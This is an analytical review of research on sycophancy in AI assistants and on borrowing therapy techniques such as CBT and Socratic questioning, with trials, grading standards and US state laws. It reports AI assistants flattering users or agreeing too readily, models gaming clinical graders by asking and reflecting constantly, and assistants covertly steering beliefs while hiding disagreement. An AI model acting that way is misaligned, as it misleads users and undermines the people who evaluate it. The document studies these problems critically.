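Baldo and colleagues also had three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, write the therapist's next turn at each point in the recorded sessions. In one version, before replying, the models had to choose one or more moves by calling a software tool for each. The percentages below are averages across the three models, and a turn can contain more than one move.

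| Move | Human clinicians | Models | Models with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 44.1% |
| Shared understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Challenge | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Without the tools, the models kept asking questions when a clinician would have moved on. In one session, a client said their marriage had ended and they felt very low and anxious. The clinician suggested starting with the depression. Of 16 replies from the models, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

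Part of this gap probably comes from the set-up. Under their instructions, the models could write only two sentences and do one thing per turn, and a single question was enough. The human therapists were speaking aloud, and even a lone "okay" counted as shared understanding. The models might have reflected more if they could have reflected and asked a question in the same turn.

Under the same instructions, the tools still reduced the average gap between models and clinicians across all the moves from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Putting the same descriptions in the prompt only reduced it to 7.3, perhaps because the model could read them without changing its behavior, whereas the tools forced it to choose. Instructions can have more effect in other settings. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used them to make a model follow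 CBT strategies.

The last row of the table matters most to a developer worried about sycophancy. The models already challenged clients about as often as clinicians did, and the tools didn't change that. The tools made the models more like therapists by replacing some questions with reflections. But even matching every percentage in the table wouldn't show that a model challenges the right beliefs or makes each move at the right moment.

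### Systems that already use the techniques

Other researchers have started from the opposite complaint, that models comfort people too much and ask too few questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, built a system that decides whether to ask a question separately from what kind of question to ask. One component picks a strategy, such as questioning, restating or reassuring. Another picks a Socratic pattern, such as asking the person to define a term or imagine that things had gone differently. A small language model then writes the reply.

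In longer conversations, this planning raised the system's score for taking the initiative in asking questions from 0.56 to 0.97. Nine raters, eight of them graduate students, scored its professionalism at 2.79 out of 3, compared with 2.64 without the planning. The dialogues were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the questions helped anyone.

The system learned when to ask from Chinese counselling records, in which 64.8% of turns used questioning. That is more than twice the rate Baldo and colleagues found among clinicians, and almost exactly the rate they considered excessive in models. The two teams labelled turns differently, but a developer who told a model to question people as often as a therapist does would still have to specify which therapists. The system also learned to ask when a counsellor would, not specifically when a belief is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues filtered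 their training questions by qualities such as empathy, relevance and brevity, none of which depended on whether the person's belief was likely to be true.

Socrates 2.0, a tool developed at Rush University Medical Center, shows how a system can build in the assumption that a user's belief is false. The user talks to a GPT-4o agent that plays a therapist. A hidden supervisor suggests improvements, and a hidden rater tracks changes in the user's belief as a sign of possible progress, so that the therapist can adjust. This design is reasonable if the belief is false. But if a user believes their sister has cut them off, and she has, a rater that counted weaker belief as progress would encourage the therapist to keep weakening a true belief.

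Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, gave the tool to 61 adults for four weeks. Symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder fell by 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. The study had no control group, so some of this improvement may have happened without the tool. Many participants liked having somewhere to think without being judged, and one said they had begun asking themselves the tool's questions without opening the app. Others found the questions repetitive, and one complained of getting questions about their questions when they wanted straight answers.

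The largest study, *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023), tested a cognitive restructuring tool with 15,531 visitors to the website of the charity Mental Health America. Each visitor wrote down a negative thought, and a language model suggested "thinking traps" it might contain and other ways to see the situation. About 68% reported a less intense emotion afterwards, and about 66% said the tool had helped them overcome the thought. People preferred suggestions they could act on. Teenagers benefited less, but simpler, more casual wording made the suggestions about 14% more helpful to 13- and 14-year-olds.

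The experiment randomly varied features of the tool, so those percentages don't show how it compares with writing the thought down unaided. The tool also looks for traps in whatever thought the person enters. It might label "She has cut me out of her life" as mind reading. That could fairly describe how the user reached the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, because people can guess correctly what someone else is thinking.

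### Feeling better and being right

Trials provide stronger evidence that therapy chatbots can relieve symptoms. C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues in which 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems either used a chatbot called Therabot or joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements among the 106 people who used Therabot.

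National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes three possible reasons the researchers suggested for Therabot's results: it drew on established therapies, people could use it whenever they liked, and it could hold an open, personal conversation. Only the first reason supports using clinical techniques as a specification, and a comparison with a waiting list can't separate its effect from those of the other two.

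Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, came closer to separating them. They assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Compared with having no chatbot, depression scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots was far too small to distinguish from chance.

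The therapy chatbot used solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a practical next step, so the trial didn't test CBT. Only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest advantage. But the trial shows that people can feel less depressed after talking to a general assistant with no therapeutic instructions. ChatGPT ran mostly on GPT-4o, which other studies found readily agreed with people about their quarrels, so relief from depression is poor evidence that an assistant handles beliefs well.

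Two other results suggest caution about the size of the benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared an app from the company Limbic with digital CBT workbooks. People spent 3.8 times as long with the app, but over six weeks it was about as effective as the workbooks.

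Limbic has also tested how skilfully an AI can deliver the therapy. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 227 people had a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. On a standard scale of CBT competence, models with the software scored 43% higher than ordinary models and also scored higher than the human therapists.

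That is good evidence that software can make a model follow a clinical standard. But the scale measures how well a therapist conducts CBT, so it can't show whether CBT was the right response to a particular message. Limbic also reports that 52% of the heaviest users of its clinical features recovered, compared with 33% of lighter users. But users decided how much to use the features, and those who were getting better may have been more likely to continue.

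None of these trials compared rules for when to challenge a belief. A trial that did would need beliefs that could later be checked. Researchers could recruit people who were waiting for an answer from a friend or relative, randomly vary whether the assistant questioned their explanation for the silence, and later find out the actual reason. A good rule would make people with mistaken explanations less confident and leave people with correct ones roughly as confident as before.

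### Two standards for the same reply

Clinical standards and anti-sycophancy objectives differ partly because they address different failures:

| | Clinical standard | Anti-sycophancy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Helping a person examine a belief or make a change | Stopping the user's wishes from moving the answer further than the evidence does |
| What judges score | Usually a session, sometimes a course of treatment | Usually one reply, or one change of answer after the user objects |
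| Role of truth | Often open at the start, for therapist and client to explore | Central when there is a known answer; otherwise consistency often stands in for it |
| Role of the user's goals | Central, and agreed with the client | Mostly outside the measure |
| How a model could game it | Ask and reflect constantly to satisfy the count | Be stubborn, cold or vague |

A reply can meet a clinical standard and still be sycophantic. An assistant could answer the café message with, "You've worked hard at your baking, and you want a place of your own. What would opening it mean to you?" This affirms something the user has done, reflects a wish they only implied and asks an open question, so a rater of motivational interviewing could give it good marks. But the user asked for an opinion on a plan that rests on weak evidence. The reply fails OpenAI's rule on constructive criticism because it encourages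 them without mentioning that weakness.

A reply to the sister message can also fail by being too confrontational: "Three days of silence doesn't show that she has cut you off. You're jumping to conclusions, and missing a wedding over a text would be an overreaction." The first sentence is accurate, and the assistant neither flatters the user nor accepts their interpretation. If it held this position when the user objected, it would also do well on a test of whether it gives in to pressure. But a clinician would object that the assistant dismisses the hurt, asks nothing about what happened, and judges a decision that is the user's to make.

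Judges can also reach opposite verdicts depending on how much of a conversation they score. A therapist might spend the first few minutes only listening, then ask the client to test a belief. If judges score one reply at a time, the opening could look like a failure to challenge. But a model that validates every message and never asks the user to test a belief would produce the same opening, so only a judge who reads further can tell them apart. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* notes that rating whole sessions by hand is slow and requires trained people, who still disagree. An automated grader would cost less, but it would need to handle the disagreements over labels.

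### Would it be a good specification?

The clinical techniques are useful to a developer mainly because they give a model something to do instead of agreeing. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, worked examples of a procedure reduced sycophancy more than an instruction alone, and Baldo and colleagues' tools also worked better than a description in the prompt. The clinical techniques are procedures of this kind, and they keep comfort separate from agreement, so a developer could use them to reduce sycophancy without making the assistant cold. Liu and colleagues' combined reply shows the possible benefit, since it weakened an unsupported belief the most and still provoked little reactance.

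Rollwage and colleagues' results give us less reason to doubt that written rules can capture a skill that therapists take years to learn, at least when clinicians judge that skill from transcripts.

A more serious objection is that the techniques begin after the hardest decision, which is whether to question a belief at all. Judith Beck had good reason to doubt Brenda's thought before asking about it. An assistant often has no such reason, and distress is a poor substitute. Suppose one user is distressed because they have seen bank statements showing that their partner is hiding money, and another is delighted with a café plan that doesn't add up. An assistant that used distress as its cue would question the first user's belief and leave the second user's alone.

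A developer could fix this by making the condition depend on how good the evidence is and who has it. But that condition would then determine much of the assistant's behavior, and the clinical techniques don't supply it. They would guide how the assistant responds once it has decided that a belief needs examining, but they offer much less help with that decision.

The developer would also need to combine the two standards carefully. Suppose a grader gives the encouraging café reply 0.9 for clinical skill and 0.2 for avoiding sycophancy, and gives a plainer reply 0.5 for each. Averaging the scores favours the encouraging reply, 0.55 to 0.50, because its warmth makes up for its failure to criticise the plan. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the plainer reply wins, 0.5 to 0.2. Using the lower score prevents a model from compensating for a lack of honesty with warmth, or the reverse.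 It also means that one unreliable score can decide the reward, so the developer would first need to find questions about challenge and endorsement that different judges answer the same way.

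## Is it honest to use therapy techniques on someone who did not ask for therapy?

A developer who rewards a model for clinical skill also rewards it for changing people's minds gently. In Tim Hua's 2025 tests with simulated psychotic users, one grading criterion drawn from a therapy manual rewarded gentle, open-ended questions that avoid direct confrontation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, commented on Hua's post that he wouldn't want AIs to relate to people in that way. He would want a model to "just outright blurt out when it thought the human was wrong" (quoted in thezvi's *AI Craziness Notes*).

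Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

1. The model believes that the user is wrong.
2. It asks questions that bring the user round to its view without the user noticing that it disagrees.
3. Changing someone's mind by hiding the disagreement is manipulation, even if the new belief is true.
4. A model that learns to do this with troubled users will do it with other people too, such as a scientist who needs to hear that a hypothesis is wrong.

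Yudkowsky concludes that developers shouldn't grade general-purpose models on how well they imitate therapists. If therapist models exist at all, he wants them to be separate.

### Does the assistant have a view to hide?

Often the assistant doesn't have the kind of belief the argument requires. It doesn't know why the sister hasn't answered, so it has no explanation to lead the user towards. Similarly, another commenter told Yudkowsky that therapists who ask open questions usually have no particular conclusion in mind. This is Padesky's standard for guided discovery. Even a model that stated everything it believed about the sister would have to say, "I don't know why she hasn't answered," and would probably then ask what the user knows.

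But therapists don't always meet Padesky's standard. Judith Beck already doubted Brenda's thought when she began asking about it. The assistant also has one definite view about the sister message, that three days of silence doesn't show the sister has cut the user off. If it kept this view to itself and asked only questions whose answers pointed that way, Yudkowsky's description would fit.

The assistant can avoid this by giving its view before it asks: "I don't think three days of silence is enough to conclude that she has cut you off. But you know her and I don't. Has something else happened that makes you think so?" The user then knows what the assistant thinks and can disagree.

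This openness may not make the techniques much less effective. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how much it changed them. People may be more sensitive about their families than about conspiracy theories, though.

Stating a view first can also lead a user who trusts the assistant to mention only the facts that fit that view. When the user's facts could easily change the assistant's mind, it makes more sense to ask questions before giving an opinion. This is honest as long as the user finds out about the disagreement, even if it doesn't come in the first sentence.

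### Tact and manipulation

Tact isn't manipulation if the user still understands that the assistant disagrees. An assistant that says "That sounds painful" before it disagrees makes the disagreement easier to hear without hiding it. One test is whether the method would still work if the assistant explained it. Explaining "I'm asking about last month because it might change what I think" would do no harm. But "I'm repeating your reasons for going to the wedding and skipping your reasons not to, because I want you to go" would probably annoy the user, with good reason.

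Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to motivational interviewing, but it applies much less when the user has named the goal. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking knows that the conversation is meant to lead toward quitting.

Whether such habits would spread to other conversations is an empirical question. Hua replied that models already learn to adapt to people from ordinary human feedback, so a small amount of training on delusional users would add little. Yudkowsky answered that this training would still make matters worse. The evidence so far gives both some support. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate on medical questions, so changing a model's manner can affect answers unrelated to comfort. But when Anthropic trained Claude on conversations about relationships, sycophancy also fell in other areas, although other changes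 to the model may have contributed.

Much of the objection still applies to what graders reward. If a grader penalizes confrontation, the model will lose marks for saying "I think you're mistaken" and will learn to disagree in ways that users don't notice. A developer could instead require that users can tell from the reply what the assistant thinks. Companies may be reluctant to do this, because bluntness isn't popular. thezvi likes Yudkowsky's proposal but doubts that the average user would. The objection doesn't apply to asking users about things only they know.

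### What a user has agreed to

An assistant could be open about its views and still give someone therapy they don't want. A therapy client has agreed to the goals, the therapist's role and a course of treatment, whereas a user may only want an answer.

Suppose the user writes, "Help me word a text telling my sister I'm not coming." If the assistant replies by asking for evidence that she has cut them off, it has replaced the user's task with its own. It should write the text. It can then add a suggestion, which the user can ignore: "If you're not sure why she's gone quiet, you could ask her before you send this."

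The more an assistant asks of a user, the more it needs the user's consent. Friends ask "Has something happened between you two?" without getting permission first, and an assistant can too. A thought record takes longer and may bring up painful memories, so the assistant should first ask, "Would you like to go through the evidence for and against this, or would you rather just talk?" If the user wants to stop partway through, the assistant should stop.

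The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has a useful definition of consent, though it applies to therapists who use AI on recordings of their sessions. Under the Act, consent must be specific, informed and revocable, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. By that standard, few people who chat with an assistant have consented to a therapeutic technique.

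Users can also ask to be challenged. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a guide from June 2026 that advises people to prompt AI to challenge their thinking or offer other perspectives. Someone who does this has asked to hear disagreement, which is much less than asking for treatment.

Therapists also have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and licensing boards can discipline those who don't. A company that runs a chatbot may have other aims. The psychologist Marie Bragg points out in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that optimising a platform for engagement is different from optimising it for patient care. Reflecting people's words and validating their feelings builds trust. That trust could help a user face a difficult question, but it could also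 keep them chatting late into the night, which a user who wants comfort hasn't agreed to.

### Who decides that a belief is unhelpful?

In cognitive restructuring, the client helps decide what counts as a more helpful belief. An assistant deciding alone might make the serious mistake of assuming that any distressing belief is unhelpful. Suppose a nurse writes, "We're so short-staffed that a patient is going to die, and I can't stop thinking about it." The belief is making the nurse miserable, but it may be true and may prompt them to report the problem. If an assistant talked them into believing "All I can do is my best", they might sleep better without the ward being any safer.

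Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for interfering with someone's inquiry, for their own good, without asking them. Alvin Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) discusses courts, which keep some kinds of evidence from jurors because it might lead them to the wrong verdict. An assistant does something similar if it leaves out a statistic about an illness because it thinks an anxious user would misread the number.

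Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in a 2013 book also called *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that such interference is sometimes justified because people tend to overrate their own judgment and so may not voluntarily adopt safeguards they need. He would allow it only when there is good evidence that it makes some people's beliefs more accurate and nobody's less accurate, and when it doesn't conflict with other kinds of reasons, such as moral ones.

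Steering users away from a belief would often fail this test. Suppose 1,000 people send the sister message, and 300 of them are right that their sister has cut them off. Leading questions that make all 1,000 less confident would help 700 and mislead 300.

If the assistant says openly that three days of silence isn't conclusive, some of those 300 may lose confidence too. But they can see the reason, compare it with what they know about their sister, and reject it. Stating the reason gives them more to consider, whereas leading questions steer them toward particular parts of the evidence.

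Saying nothing can also be wrong. In *The Duty to Object* (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that when someone says something you take to be false, unwarranted or harmful, you may be obliged to say so. She says that, as with the duty to be charitable, how much this requires of a person depends on what other people are doing and on that person's social position. A user who tells the whole family about the sister will probably hear some objections, but if the user tells only an assistant, nobody else is there to object.

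The company that trains an assistant can have duties, even if it is debatable whether the assistant can. Staying quiet may also mislead the user, since Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The assistant has a duty to say that the silence doesn't settle the matter and to explain why, but it doesn't have to convince the user. If the user disagrees, the assistant shouldn't keep returning to the subject while they are trying to write a text.

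### One policy for millions of people

A therapist who is too quick to doubt that a family rift is permanent might mislead a few dozen clients a year, and another therapist may make the opposite mistake. When one company's assistant has the same tendency, it affects everyone who brings up the subject, and always in the same direction.

Small effects can add up across an assistant's many users. Suppose an assistant has 900 million weekly users, 1% of them raise a particular moral question in a given week, and its replies change the minds of 1% of those who ask. That would be 90,000 people. The percentages are invented, but a therapist who was slightly too sure of something could not change that many minds in a week.

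The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns that models learn mostly from English-language and Western material and reflect its cultural norms. Suppose a user sends a third of their salary to their parents and resents it. An assistant might suggest setting boundaries, which is common advice in American self-help, even though the user's community regards the money as an ordinary obligation. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. A therapist could make the same mistake, but would have weeks to learn more about the family.

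Companies also have to decide what counts as a mistake. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics said the bill would have made companies and regulators the arbiters of fact by requiring factually accurate answers. This is a reasonable worry about contested questions, but a poor reason to leave a user misinformed about paracetamol. A company that told its assistant never to judge beliefs would also apply one policy to millions of people, and many of them would go uncorrected.

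One advantage of scale is that researchers can send an assistant the same question a thousand times, vary who seems to be asking, and publish the results. Nobody can do that with a therapist's private sessions. If a company publishes its policy on contested beliefs, outsiders can check whether the assistant follows it and object if they think the policy is wrong.

### Religious, political and moral beliefs

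These beliefs are a good test of such a policy, because people disagree about them for reasons that no therapist's training can settle.

A user might write, "I got ill because God is punishing me for leaving my husband." This painful thought looks like the kind that cognitive restructuring is meant to change. The assistant can explain what doctors know about the causes of the illness. It isn't qualified to say that God doesn't punish people, and "A loving God wouldn't do that" would be a theological claim presented as comfort. It could ask what the user's faith teaches about illness, or whether there is a religious leader they trust. These questions may lead the user to a different view that comes from their own tradition.

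Political beliefs often include a claim that the assistant can check. If someone writes, "The council spends half its budget on cycle lanes, so I'm voting against the mayor," and the published figure is 2%, the assistant should correct the figure. It should not challenge the vote, since the user may have other reasons for it. Someone could test whether an assistant is even-handed by also sending an equally false claim from one of the mayor's supporters, such as "The cycle lanes have halved the traffic," and comparing how firmly it corrects each one.

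A moral conviction can cause distress without being mistaken. A user who says "Eating meat is wrong, and I can't sit at the table while my family does it" may dread Sunday lunch every week. This might count as rigid thinking on a therapist's checklist. But an assistant that tried to loosen the belief because it causes distress would be taking a side in a moral dispute without giving any argument. The assistant can set out the main arguments on both sides if the user asks whether the belief is right, and it can help them get through Sunday lunch if that is what they want.

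An assistant should not always stay neutral when someone else could get hurt. Suppose a father writes that his adult daughter has shamed the family and that he has a right to lock her in her room until she leaves her boyfriend. The assistant should tell him directly that he has no such right and that this would harm her. It can say this without telling him what to think about honour or dating. Gentle questions that draw out his mixed feelings could be useful later, but asking them instead of saying no would be dishonest.

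### What the law allows

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey that an app company published in October. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ a good deal, and "ban" is too strong a word for some of them. The table compares four of them with Utah's, which allows mental-health chatbots under certain conditions. The last column is an interpretation of the laws.

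| State | Main restriction | Does it cover a general assistant that borrows a technique? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Probably not for an occasional question, but the definition of therapy is broad |
| Nevada | Companies may not present an AI as a therapist, or supply one "specifically programmed" to do a mental health professional's work | Possibly, depending on how the developer trained it |
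| Colorado | Companies may not claim that an AI provides psychotherapy, and therapists may use AI with clients only in limited ways | Probably not, if the company makes no such claim |
| Tennessee | Companies may not advertise an AI as a qualified mental health professional | Only if the company makes that claim |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell what users type | Only if the assistant counts as a mental-health chatbot |

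The Illinois act, in force since August 2025, is the hardest to interpret. It defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover a lot. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes reflecting a person's thoughts and offering empathy, which assistants do routinely. But that definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and the act uses it to limit what licensed professionals may delegate to AI.

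The act also exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. Whether a conversation counts as self-help material is unclear. Asking the user what else could explain the sister's silence is unlikely to break the law. A six-week course of cognitive restructuring for depression from the same assistant would be much riskier. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

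Nevada Legislature's *AB406* gives developers a reason to avoid writing therapy techniques into a model's specification, even if doing so would make the model safer for users. The law covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional care if a person provided it. A model that picked up Socratic questions from its general training probably doesn't fit that description. A regulator would have a better case if the developer wrote cognitive restructuring into a specification and trained the model to follow it. The developer could reduce this risk by writing rules about unsupported claims and one-sided accounts instead of rules for treating anyone's condition.

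The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), which took effect in August, draws a clearer line. It allows companies to offer self-help, coaching and journaling tools that don't diagnose or treat mental disorders, as long as they clearly disclose that the tools are no substitute for clinical care. A general assistant that helps someone think through a quarrel seems closer to these tools than to psychotherapy.

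California's legislature approved a bill on AI and mental health professionals by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *Mental health professionals* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he thought the restrictions were too broad. One would have required a professional to approve even routine screening decisions.

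### What psychologists advise

The American Psychological Association's advisory, which has no legal force, explicitly covers general-purpose chatbots. In it, the association tells people not to rely on them for psychotherapy and asks lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also criticises chatbots for agreeing too much, whereas clinicians learn both to support patients and to challenge them. Mitch Prinstein, the association's senior science adviser, told Scientific American that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction", which he thinks chatbots lack.

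These positions are compatible if an assistant can disagree with people without claiming to treat them. The association's guide for users assumes this is possible, since it recommends asking AI to challenge them and to suggest strategies based on established therapies.

Psychologists have reason to be cautious. In a survey of 1,242 psychologists, 97% said chatbots may inadvertently reinforce harmful behaviour or delusional beliefs. Of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case to report may have been more likely to answer. The 15% is also a share of psychologists, not patients, so it doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm.

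The association also wants developers to make clear that users are talking to an AI, as Utah's law requires of mental-health chatbots. That would stop a user from mistaking the assistant for a therapist, but they wouldn't learn from it that the assistant doubts what they said about their sister.
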